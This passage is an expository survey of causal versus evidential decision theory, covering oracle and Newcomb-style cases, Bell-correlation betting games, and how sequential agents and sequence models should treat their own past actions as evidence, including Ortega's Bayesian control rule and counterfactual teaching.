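On some versions of CDT, including Lewis's, the agent uses the objective chance of each result given its act. If the coin's chance of landing heads is still 50%, the ticket is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and the agent should buy it despite knowing that it will lose. Gallow calls this terrible advice. Buying a ticket doesn't affect the coin, so when the agent considers what would happen if it bought one, it should hold fixed how the coin will land, even though the landing is in the future and a matter of chance. The ticket is then worth −$50, because the agent knows it will lose.

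The same reasoning does not make tails fixed in the case of the two coins. Suppose the agent is going to flip the white coin. The prophecy is then about the white coin, and it carries no information about how the black one would have landed. Flipping the black coin would have been worth (2/3) × $90 − (1/3) × $90 = $30. If the agent is going to flip the black coin, on the other hand, it will lose $90. Let b be its credence that it will flip the black coin. The expected value of doing so under CDT is

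−90b + 30(1 − b) = 30 − 120b

This is positive if b is below 25%. The table compares the recommendations when the agent is certain of the prophecy.

| | EDT | CDT, on Gallow's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | Don't buy it | Don't buy it |
| The two coins | Flip the white coin | Flip the black coin if less than 25% sure of doing so, and otherwise the white one |
| The armour | Don't buy it | Buy it if more than 20% sure of doing so, and otherwise don't |

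Under EDT, the pauper keeps his savings because he is sure to survive either way. Gallow thinks this confuses "I will survive" with "I will survive whatever I do". He suggests imagining a friend in the same position who buys the armour and survives. The armour very probably saved the friend's life, so someone who knew all this would not call the purchase a waste.

But CDT's advice changes with the agent's predictions about itself. An agent that notices itself following the advice to flip the black coin will find that the advice has reversed. Gallow accepts that this is a problem but says it is not new. In an older example from Gibbard and Harper, a person must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted the person would choose. Whichever city the person sets out for, they come to expect that the other would be safer. Under Gallow's proposed revision of CDT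 for such cases, the pauper should buy the armour whatever he expects to do.

Another of his examples makes a fact about the past depend on the choice. Santa has wrapped a toy for one child and a lump of coal for that child's sister. The child is about to put a sticker on one of the parcels, and the oracle has said that the parcel with the sticker will contain the toy. Under EDT, the child should put the sticker on their own parcel. Under CDT it doesn't matter, because the sticker can't change what Santa packed. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a version of CDT that agrees with EDT here, and Gallow objects that it would recommend paying $90 for the right to place a sticker that changes nothing. In Gallow's model, though, the oracle's words depend on where the sticker goes. If the child had put it on the parcel with the coal, the oracle would probably have predicted coal, so the child should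 not hold the prophecy fixed even after hearing it.

A prophecy can even concern the choice itself. Suppose the agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will take $1. Gallow thinks the agent should still take the $100. As it leans towards the larger sum while deliberating, it gains evidence that the prophecy is false or that it has misremembered what the oracle said. Reuben Stern has proposed holding foreknowledge fixed when evaluating acts, but it is then unclear how to evaluate taking the $100, since the agent would have to suppose that it takes both sums when it can take only one. Gallow's advice is better, although an agent that always followed it would never meet a reliable oracle of this kind.

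### Bets on distant particles

Physicists can prepare two particles in an *entangled* state, so that measurements on them give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) uses a game to argue that CDT can lead an agent to bet against these correlations, however often it has seen them.

Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a long row of numbered boxes. Each box has a red button and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and the box then stops working. Alice and Charlie choose their buttons at the same moment. For each pair of boxes with the same number, a game-show host multiplies the numbers on the two marbles. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates a score:

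F = M(red, red) + M(red, green) + M(green, red) − M(green, green)

Here M is the average product for a combination of colours, with Alice's colour listed first. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if F is above 2.8. Nearly everyone who has played has won.

Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble with numbers on them. For a single pair of boxes, call Alice's numbers a_r and a_g and Charlie's b_r and b_g, with r for red and g for green. The four products then combine to give

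a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the choice of buttons is independent of the numbers inside, F can't average more than 2. The host explains the winners by saying that the boxes' mechanism predicted which buttons people would press and set the numbers accordingly. If so, each of the four averages comes from boxes with a different mix of numbers, so the limit no longer applies.

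Alice can't change the numbers already inside the boxes. If she follows CDT, she assigns them the same probabilities whichever buttons she considers pressing, expects F to be at most 2, and takes the $1,000. If she follows EDT, she relies on the record of past winners and plays.

Laboratories can set up the same game with entangled particles, where the buttons correspond to a choice of measurements. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. CDT's recommendation depends on what explains the correlations, and physicists disagree about that.

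| Causal reading | Highest F under CDT, according to Cavalcanti | Does a CDT agent play? |
|---|---|---|
| The correlations have no causal explanation | 2 | No |
| Each measurement can influence the distant result | 2.83 | Yes |
| *Superdeterminism*: earlier conditions fix both the results and the choice of measurements | 2 | No |
| The choice of measurement influences the particles' past | 2.83 | Yes |

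Cavalcanti adds that an agent needs only a little credence, ε, in one of the readings with a limit of 2. The expected score is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), so the host can set the winning score slightly higher. But limiting the expected score is not enough, because the prize depends on whether F passes the winning score. An agent with 5% credence in superdeterminism, and the rest in readings that allow 2.83, would think it had about a 95% chance of winning and would give up $1,000 to play. The host could restore the conflict by offering $960,000 for not playing. The CDT agent would then take the money and the EDT agent would play.

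In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) argue that CDT conflicts with the statistics of EPR experiments on three of eight hypotheses about those experiments. They concede that their argument fails on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) reply that these experiments are not Newcomb problems, and that a causal theorist should take account of every lawlike correlation, including any without a cause. Schwarz objects that Ahmed's own version of the argument uses the assumptions about chance that the physicist John Bell refuted in 1964.

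These replies seem right if the correlations are read as having no cause. Alice can hold Charlie's result fixed, because she can't affect it, and still use the physical law that connects his result with hers. She then gets the quantum probabilities and plays. Cavalcanti reaches a limit of 2 only by assuming that some earlier state of the world screens off the two results from each other, and someone who thinks the correlations have no cause needn't accept that assumption.

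The replies don't help with superdeterminism, on which the particles' past is correlated with Alice's choice. In that case, a CDT agent has to say that the prize was only ever available to people who choose irrationally, as two-boxers say about the million in Newcomb's problem.

### Travellers who know what happened

The oracle in Gallow's cases brings news to somebody else, but a time traveller may have to choose while remembering such news. Suppose Ruth saw on Tuesday that a storm had flattened all her seedlings. On Wednesday she travels back to Monday evening with a cover that protects seedlings in nine storms out of ten. Laying it takes 1 unit of effort, and the seedlings are worth 10. There is only one Tuesday, so what she saw will happen.

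Ruth is certain to lose the seedlings either way, so under EDT laying the cover is worth −1 and she shouldn't lay it. On Gallow's reading of CDT, the case resembles the two coins. If she isn't going to lay the cover, then laying it would probably have saved the seedlings and would have been worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If she is going to lay it, this must be one of the times it fails, so laying it is worth −1. If c is her credence that she will lay it, the expected value of laying it is 8 − 9c, so she should lay it unless she is more than about 89% sure that she will.

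Fernandes denies that Ruth can reasonably deliberate about saving the seedlings. On Fernandes's account of causation, described earlier, deliberating for the sake of an outcome makes sense only if the agent's other evidence leaves that outcome open. A traveller who knows how things turned out has evidence that already settles it. Ruth can still deliberate about things she doesn't know, such as whether to visit her neighbour on Monday night.

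Gallow's treatment of the prophecy about the $1 suggests instead that Ruth becomes less sure of what she remembers once she starts to deliberate. This is reasonable if she only glanced at the garden through a wet window. If she took photographs and spent Wednesday clearing up, she should doubt the cover before she doubts the storm damage. So it seems that Fernandes is right about travellers with very good evidence, and Gallow is right about those whose evidence is weak enough for a firm intention to outweigh it.

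### Time or causal dependence

A rule to hold the past fixed and let the future vary fails in several of these cases. The coin in the ticket example hasn't landed yet, but an agent that lets the result vary will buy a ticket it knows will lose. The prophecy about the sticker has already been made, but it depends on what the child does. For Ruth in the time machine, the storm is in her own past but in the garden's future, so the rule has to specify whose time counts. The rule is also unclear for Charlie's marble, because in relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two sufficiently distant events came first.

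A rule that holds fixed whatever the act doesn't affect handles all of these cases. Its advice may still shift with the agent's expectations about itself, as with the two coins, but it also does so when Death waits in Aleppo or Damascus, a case that involves no foreknowledge.

Suzie's bet counts against both rules. P is about the past, and she can't affect it, yet if she holds it fixed, she misses out on a dollar she could have won. Neither rule takes into account that a fact she can't affect can rule out one of the acts she is comparing. Superdeterminism would create a similar difficulty in laboratory experiments, but Cavalcanti says it has very low credibility, because it requires the particles' past to match the experimenters' choices as if by conspiracy.

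## How an agent should learn from its own past actions

Most of the agents discussed so far choose only once. If an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, each choice is part of its history by the time it makes the next. While a CDT agent is deciding whether to take an act, it does not treat the act as evidence about anything the act doesn't affect. This rule doesn't settle what the agent should infer from the act after taking it.

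Suppose Ruth decided at eight o'clock to stay in bed. At nine the curtains are still closed, and she wonders whether to phone her neighbour to ask him to carry the seedlings indoors. This would prevent all 10 units of damage if a storm comes, but asking would cause her 3 units of embarrassment. If she still thinks a storm has a probability of 24%, the call prevents 2.4 units of damage on average, which is less than the embarrassment, so she shouldn't make it. If she counts staying in bed as a sign of low pressure, the probability is 40%, the call prevents 4 units on average, and she should make it.

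Everitt and colleagues' model of a single choice is the source of the formulas for conditioning and intervening. Everitt and colleagues let a causal agent treat an action as evidence once the action is over, but Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, hold that an agent should never use its own actions as evidence and should learn only from what it observes.

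### Agents that act and observe in turn

In the longer model from Everitt and colleagues, the agent takes an action aₜ at step t and then receives a percept eₜ with some utility. The history hₜ is everything that happened before that step. A *policy* gives an action for every possible history, and the agent cares about its total utility over a fixed lifetime. A hidden state s, fixed at the start, may influence every action and percept. The agent's model of the world includes probabilities for its own actions, such as the probability that an infected agent will pet a kitten.

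They define three agents, which use different probabilities for the next percept:

- The *causal* agent uses P(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)).
- The *action-evidential* agent uses P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ).
- The *policy-evidential* agent uses P(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ, π), where π is its plan for all later steps. It therefore also conditions on what it would do in situations that may never arise.

Each agent values an action by adding the utility of each percept that might follow to the value of continuing from there, then averaging the totals, weighted by its own probabilities. It considers only policies that it would still want to follow when the time came.

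The causal agent's probability expands to

P(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)) = Σₛ P(s | hₜ) P(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ)

The action-evidential agent uses P(s | hₜ, aₜ) in place of P(s | hₜ), as an EDT agent does with a single choice. But the history hₜ includes the agent's earlier actions, and the causal agent conditions on those in the ordinary way:

P(s | hₜ) ∝ P(s) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the product runs over the earlier steps. So the causal agent uses every past action as evidence about the hidden state, but not the action it is now choosing. This matches Ramsey's view that a person's choice is irrelevant to the past only for that person, and only while they are making it.

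In Newcomb's problem, the agent's belief about the opaque box therefore changes abruptly when it acts. If the oracle is wrong 1% of the time and the agent thinks the two choices are equally likely, then while choosing it uses a probability of 0.5 that the box is full. If it then takes both boxes but leaves the opaque one closed until the evening, the probability falls to 0.01 as soon as it has acted, although the box's contents have not changed.

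The size of the jump depends on how well the agent can predict itself. If q is its probability of taking one box, the probability of a full box falls by 0.98q when it takes both. The drop is 0.49 when q is 0.5 but less than 0.01 when q is 0.01, so an agent that was almost sure it would take both boxes learns almost nothing from doing so. A larger jump can lead an agent to pay to bind itself in advance or to accept combinations of bets that lose money.

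A causal agent could also intervene on its whole plan instead of just the next action. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent would assign the same probabilities to the next percept as the ordinary causal agent. Each intervention removes the factor P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) for a planned action, so the plan is no evidence about s. The only other factors from later steps are the probabilities of later percepts, which sum to 1. EDT can therefore be extended to a series of choices in two natural ways, but CDT in only one.

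### The kitten and the doctor

A longer version of the parasite example distinguishes the two evidential agents. In it, half of all agents carry the parasite. A doctor charges 4 units and always cures it, while an infected agent that goes untreated loses 10. Among agents that skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time. Infected agents pet 80% of the kittens they meet, and healthy agents pet 20%. Petting a kitten is worth 1 unit.

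Everitt and colleagues report that the causal agent goes to the doctor. If it skipped the doctor and met a kitten, it would lower its estimate of the probability that it was infected from 50% to 17%, because healthy agents are more likely to meet one. Petting the kitten would not affect the infection, so the agent would pet it. Skipping the doctor therefore loses 5 units on average through illness and gains 0.6 through petting, for a total of −4.4, while going to the doctor gives −4. If this agent had skipped the doctor and petted a kitten, it would afterwards have raised its estimate from 17% to 44%.

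The action-evidential agent would not pet the kitten, because its probability of infection would be 44% if it did and only about 5% if it didn't. If it skips the doctor, it expects a 40% chance of meeting no kitten and being ill, and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten, not petting it, and facing the 5% risk. The expected utility of skipping the doctor is therefore 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29, so this agent also goes to the doctor.

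The policy-evidential agent wouldn't pet a kitten either, but it treats this fact as evidence even before it has met one. It therefore lowers its probability of infection to 35%, values skipping the doctor at −3.55, and stays at home.

| Agent | Would it pet a kitten? | Value of skipping the doctor | Does it pay 4 for the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | −4.40 | Yes |
| Action-evidential | No | −4.29 | Yes |
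| Policy-evidential | No | −3.55 | No |

The last result depends on how the model treats infected agents that meet no kitten. The agent conditions on its history *matching* the policy, which isn't quite the same as conditioning on what it would do if it met a kitten. Infected agents that meet no kitten still have a second action, which has no consequences, and the calculation assumes that this action matches the policy half the time. Without it, those agents would match the policy automatically, the probability of infection would be 51%, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor. If the agent conditioned directly on being the sort of agent that leaves kittens alone, the probability would be 20%, and it would stay at home with more confidence. The example shows that the two evidential agents can disagree, but not which of them would usually see the doctor.

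Everitt and colleagues argue that a policy-evidential agent couldn't adopt most of the plans that might seem to give it control over the weather too. If it planned to do something wildly out of character when it rained, rainy histories would be less likely given its plan. But if it did rain, the strange action would usually not be the best one available, so the agent wouldn't take it.

The causal agent's choices depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can rewrite any model so that it has only one hidden state and everything else is chance, without changing the probability of any history. Both evidential agents behave as before in the rewritten model, but the causal agent agrees with the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem it would take one box, because the payout is now a chance event that follows the choice. Everitt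 and colleagues regard what belongs in the hidden state as an open question in general, but the answer is clear in Newcomb's problem, because the rewritten model is wrong about when the oracle filled the box.

### Past actions as interventions

Ortega and Braun start with a design problem. An engineer has to build a controller for a machine without knowing which of several environments it will run in. She has a good controller for each environment and wants to combine them into one that behaves as much as possible like the controller for the environment the machine is actually in.

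If the machine only had to *predict* its observations, there would be a standard solution. It would give each environment a weight, update the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation, and use them to average the predictions. If the machine used the same method for actions, it would also update the weights after each of its own actions. It would then count an action typical of the controller for environment 3 as evidence that it was in environment 3.

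They explain the error with the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated figures to her data, because they only reflect what the model already contained. But suppose she sends the simulated figures to the source of the original data, which produces new data in response. She should learn from the new data, and to interpret it she has to know which figures she sent. She therefore treats the simulated figures as fixed inputs that are not themselves evidence.

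The same treatment of actions gives the *Bayesian control rule*. In the notation used above, the weight of a hidden state s is

w(s) ∝ P(s) × Πᵢ P(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

and the probability of taking the action a next is

Σₛ w(s) P(a | s, hₜ)

The formula for w(s) is the causal agent's formula for P(s | hₜ) without the factors P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ). The table shows which of its own actions each agent uses as evidence about the hidden state.

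| Agent | Past actions | The action it is considering | Planned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-evidential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action-evidential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal | Yes | No | No |
| Bayesian control rule | No | No | No |

A machine can follow the rule by drawing one hidden state at random according to the weights and doing what the controller for that state would do, a method known as Thompson sampling. This differs from maximizing expected utility. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, say that their problem differs from the usual one of finding the best controller under uncertainty. But the weights do not depend on Thompson sampling, so a CDT agent could use them too.

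Ortega (2010), in *Logic, Reasoning under Uncertainty and Causality*, argues for the rule on the grounds that present actions can't change the past, so choosing a result, unlike observing it, teaches an agent nothing about the result's unknown cause. This reason is not enough by itself, because observing a result doesn't change the past either, and it is still evidence. Whether a choice is evidence about the unknown cause depends on whether that cause influenced the choice.

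### Two urns

*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2014) compares watching a choice with making one. Urn A contains three black balls and one white, and urn B contains three white and one black. Urn A starts on the left, and somebody swaps the urns with probability one half. A player then picks the left or the right urn, and someone draws a ball from it. A player who knows the urns' positions picks urn A three times in four.

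Suppose Ruth watches such a player pick the left urn. Urn A is probably on the left, so the probability that the urns were swapped falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Now suppose Ruth has to pick without knowing whether there was a swap. The informed player picks left and right equally often overall, so she copies those odds by tossing a coin, and picks the left urn. The coin toss doesn't depend on where the urns are, so the probability of a swap is still 1/2. She would wrongly conclude that it was 1/4 if she conditioned on her pick as though the informed player had made it.

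She can learn from what happens next. If the ball from the left urn is black, that urn is more likely to be A, and the probability of a swap falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If she had also counted her own pick as evidence, it would have fallen to 1/10, which would be correct for someone who saw the informed player pick the left urn and then saw the black ball.

### Setting the barometer

Treating an action as an intervention can also help an agent learn more from what it observes afterwards. Ortega imagines a visitor from another planet who knows that barometer readings and the weather are correlated but not which causes the other. Suppose a low reading goes with rain, and a high one with sun, three times in four. (Ortega pairs high readings with rain, the reverse of a real barometer.) Rain and sun are equally common, and the visitor thinks the two causal hypotheses are equally likely.

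The visitor first sees a high reading and then sees that it is raining. This combination has a probability of 1/8 under both hypotheses, so the probability of each hypothesis stays at 1/2. The visitor will never learn which hypothesis is true by only observing readings, however many there are.

Now suppose the visitor sets the barometer to high and then sees rain. If the weather controls the barometer, changing the reading does nothing to the weather, and rain had a probability of 1/2. If the barometer controls the weather, a high reading should usually have brought sun, and rain had a probability of only 1/4. The probability that the weather controls the barometer is therefore

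(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

If it had been sunny instead, the same calculation would have given 2/5.

Setting the barometer does not favour either hypothesis by itself, but it lets the visitor use the weather to distinguish between them. This works only if the weather did not influence the visitor's decision. If the visitor set the barometer to high because the sky looked grey, rain would be likely under both hypotheses, so it would be weak evidence for either.

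### When the answers agree

For the same history, the causal agent's beliefs and those given by the control rule differ only by the factor Πᵢ P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ). If this product is the same for every hidden state that is still possible, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so the two sets of beliefs are identical.

This happens whenever each action depended only on what the agent had already seen, plus chance that is independent of the hidden state. In that case

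P(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) = P(aᵢ | hᵢ)

for every s, and the past actions carry no further information. A program that chooses its moves from its recorded inputs and a random number generator meets this condition in most environments. An oracle that has read the program's code creates an exception, unless the program can already work out what its code will make it do.

Ruth's case does not meet the condition, because the air pressure influences her in a way she can't observe. She stays in bed on 35 mornings in every 100, and a storm follows on 14 of those 35. If she phones her neighbour on all 35, she loses 105 units in embarrassment, but if she follows the control rule and never phones, she loses 140 units in seedlings. So at nine o'clock she should count having stayed in bed as evidence, as the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues would.

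In the urn case, ordinary conditioning goes wrong because the probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 describe a player who knows whether there was a swap, and Ruth doesn't. If she uses probabilities that describe her own behaviour, P(left | swap) and P(left | no swap) are both 1/2, so conditioning on her pick leaves the probability of a swap at 1/2 and no intervention is needed.

Ortega considers a similar repair, which adds a variable to the model for whether the player knows about the swap. He objects that the player might not know the value of that variable either, so the model would need another variable for whether she knows the first one, and so on without end. His objection seems too pessimistic, since Ruth can tell that nobody has shown her the urns.

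The right answer therefore depends on whom P(a | s) describes. If it accurately describes the agent itself, as Everitt and colleagues assume, the agent should condition on its past actions. If it describes somebody better informed, the agent should treat those actions as interventions. An agent that isn't sure which kind of model it has may do better not to treat its own actions as evidence. It could miss some evidence, as Ruth would, but a mistaken model of itself could make it certain of something it has no evidence for.

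Ortega also asks how an agent can tell which events are its own actions, but leaves the question open. Human brains seem to have a mechanism for this. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, so the brain doesn't mistake the resulting sensations for external ones. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### Self-delusion

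Engineers often train a *sequence model* to predict the next item in recorded data, then use its predictions to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a system can treat its own guesses as facts, an error called *self-delusion*.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that do not include this knowledge. The model works perfectly as a prediction system. It expects the expert to open each box with probability 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize.

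The model then has to play in the expert's place, and it picks box 1 at random. In the recordings, the opened box always contained the prize, so a model that conditions on its own pick assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picks. If it instead treats its pick as an intervention, the probability stays at 1/2, which is correct. The model that conditions on its pick also can't learn properly from finding the frog, because it gave that outcome probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on an event with probability zero.

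The error can also persist through a long series of informative results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In three runs of twenty rounds each, the model treated its past actions as interventions. It explored several machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three. In another three runs of the same length, the model conditioned on its past actions. It ended up mostly playing the best machine in one run and mostly played a worse machine in each of the other two.

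Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should make it less confident that machine 3 is the best, dividing the odds of machine 3 relative to each other machine by three. But an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best as if it isn't, so a model that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six. As a result, the odds double every time it plays machine 3 and loses.

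Language models face a version of this problem because people usually write with knowledge that isn't in the text. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu. If a model guesses the same sentence and then continues as though a person had written it, it treats its own guess as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food system keeps returning to cheeseburgers even though the customer has said twice that the menu has tacos. They add that training a model on its own text would reinforce its errors in the same way.

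How much this matters depends on what else the model can observe. If a customer pastes the menu into the conversation, the model's earlier guesses should have little effect on what it concludes. The error is likely to be worse when the text is ambiguous and the model can't check it. Ortega and colleagues support their claims about language models with mathematics and an imagined conversation, so they explain how such errors could arise but not how often they do.

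A system can make the same mistake when it takes a desired result as input and chooses actions that went with that result in the recordings. Suppose that all the gamblers who became rich in some recordings had bet everything on red. A system that conditions on becoming rich will also bet on red, because it treats its goal as evidence that the ball will land there. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action and should not count as evidence about the world.

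### Training a model to ignore its own guesses

Ortega and colleagues propose a method of training called *counterfactual teaching*:

1. The model predicts what an expert would do, without knowing the hidden state, and samples an action from its prediction.
2. The expert, who does know the hidden state, reveals what they would have done.
3. The training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever action the model itself took.
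4. The model's own action goes into the history, the environment responds to it, and the next round begins.

The model now learns from histories that contain its own actions instead of the expert's. It chose those actions without access to the hidden state, so they carry no extra information about that state, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence. After this training, conditioning on an action therefore gives the same result as intervening on it.

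A conversational model needs to distinguish its own words from its users' words, because the same words call for different updates depending on who produced them. Three words with two possible values each give 8 possible histories. If each word can also come from either the model or someone else, there are 64, and the model has to learn the right response to each.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. Recordings aren't enough because they don't show what would have happened next if the expert had taken the model's action instead. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a situation with a different hidden state, so collecting more recordings doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

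Recent work on *world models*, systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions, addresses a related error. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) proposes a model that treats each action as set from outside and cuts its links with whatever led to it. Resani and Shi (2026) point out in *Do-JEPA* that training a model to predict what happens next does not teach it to separate what an action caused from what merely happened alongside it. They save the state of a simulator, run it forwards once with the action and once with a reference action, and train the model to predict the difference. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so the difference shows what the action did.

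Compared with a control trained on the same data, this reduced the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% on natural sequences of actions and by about 20% on three other benchmarks in which the physics changed. Models trained this way from the start became worse at predicting what actually happened, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided this problem. The experiments concern what a model expects an action to do, not what it concludes from having acted, which is the subject of self-delusion. The method also needs a simulator that researchers can rewind, so recordings of an expert are not enough.

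## What happens when the agent will choose again

In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the game after the oracle has filled the boxes. If it hears earlier, it may be able to influence her prediction, for example by committing to take only one box. Under CDT, it then has a reason to restrict its later choice, but this reason disappears once she has made her prediction. An agent that holds the past fixed can therefore make plans that it will later prefer to abandon.

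### Signing a contract

Everitt and colleagues add a contract to Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign it, and must then pay a fine of $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking both boxes brings in only $1,000 more than taking one, so a CDT agent that has signed takes one box.

Suppose the oracle is 99% accurate and the agent can sign before she makes her prediction. She will take the contract into account, so signing affects what she puts in the opaque box:

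- Sign, then take one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 300,000 = $690,000
- Refuse, then take both boxes: $11,000, as in the original game

The CDT agent signs, and it would have paid up to $979,000 to do so. Now suppose that the oracle has already filled the boxes, and let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full:

- Sign, then take one box: 1,000,000p − 300,000
- Refuse, then take both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

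Refusing is now better by $301,000 whatever p is. The agent would refuse even a free contract, because keeping to it would cost $1,000.

For the same reason, an agent that signed in time would later pay up to $1,000 to get out of the contract. If the oracle expects somebody to sell the agent a release, she will predict that it takes both boxes, and the contract will have been a waste of money. So the contract helps only if the agent can't easily get out of it.

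Everitt and colleagues reach the same verdicts with different figures. In their model, signing guarantees that the oracle predicts one box, so signing is worth $700,000. They value refusing at $501,000, because their causal agent doesn't treat its planned acts as evidence and initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. At other prices, the verdicts can differ. If the contract cost $600,000, their agent would value signing at $400,000 and refusing at $501,000, so it would refuse. A CDT agent that expected to take both boxes if it refused, and expected the oracle to foresee this, would value signing at $390,000 and refusing at $11,000, so it would sign. Signing seems right, since anyone who knew the agent would take both boxes would expect the opaque one to be empty.

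An EDT agent doesn't need the contract, because it will take one box anyway. But it faces a similar conflict over information. In another variant from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent takes both boxes once it has seen the contents, so it prefers not to look. Their policy-evidential agent, which also treats its plans as evidence, expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut. The CDT agent is indifferent.

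### Binding

The contract works by changing the payoffs, but an agent that has signed it still makes a choice. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed a stronger form of commitment, which they called *binding*. As Schwarz explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne showed that this ability would help in several puzzles involving infinity, and concluded that ideally rational agents need it.

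Binding lets a causal theorist explain how a rational agent could take one box. The agent binds itself before the prediction, when doing so affects what the oracle puts in the box. When the boxes are in front of it, it takes one without making a choice. Schwarz therefore holds that a rational agent may take one box, but that nobody can rationally *decide* to.

Christopher Meacham compares the claim that rational agents need to be able to bind themselves with the claim that they need to be able to randomize, which he thinks is clearly false. Schwarz has defended the claim about randomizing and has some sympathy for the one about binding. Their disagreement is about what an ideal agent would be like. It doesn't help an agent that can't bind itself and still has to choose between one box and two.

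Most versions of Newcomb's problem give no warning, so the agent can't bind itself in time. Wolfgang Spohn suggested that people should bind themselves in advance to take one box in any such game, even if they don't expect to play one. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them has tried to detect what the agent would do in the *original* problem. She puts the million in the opaque box only if she concludes that the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, since nobody's choice in it affects the contents. If the predictors are accurate, the payoffs are:

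| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Schwarz concludes that nobody can say which disposition is more profitable without knowing which game is more common. He makes the same point about functional decision theory, a one-boxing theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

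One of Schwarz's readers replied that games like Newcomb's are common in ordinary life, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, while demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so these situations may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The reader is probably right that such demons are rare, but this supports a policy of becoming trustworthy while others are still forming their judgements, and a CDT agent can adopt that policy too.

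### Newcomb Insurance

In the contract case, the oracle makes her prediction between the agent's two choices. In Newcomb Insurance, from Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, both choices come after the prediction. As Schwarz describes the case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table shows the total payoffs.

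| Choice and bet | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. Once the agent has chosen its boxes, a bet that she was right is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and a bet that she was wrong is worth −$24. CDT and EDT agree about this bet because the choice of boxes is now in the past, and both theories treat it as evidence.

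A CDT agent that foresees its bet compares only the two rows in which it bets that she was right. If it is confident that she predicted one box, it takes one box and expects $125. If it is confident that she predicted both, it takes both and expects $25. But in each case, making the other choice of boxes and the other bet would have paid $50 more, whatever she predicted.

Ahmed targets the simplest argument for two-boxing, that one-boxers know they could have done better by taking both boxes. He argues that if this counts against one-boxers, it should also count against a CDT agent that knowingly forgoes $50. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that Ahmed concedes that the same complaint applies to EDT. An EDT agent takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, which is also $50 worse than taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong.

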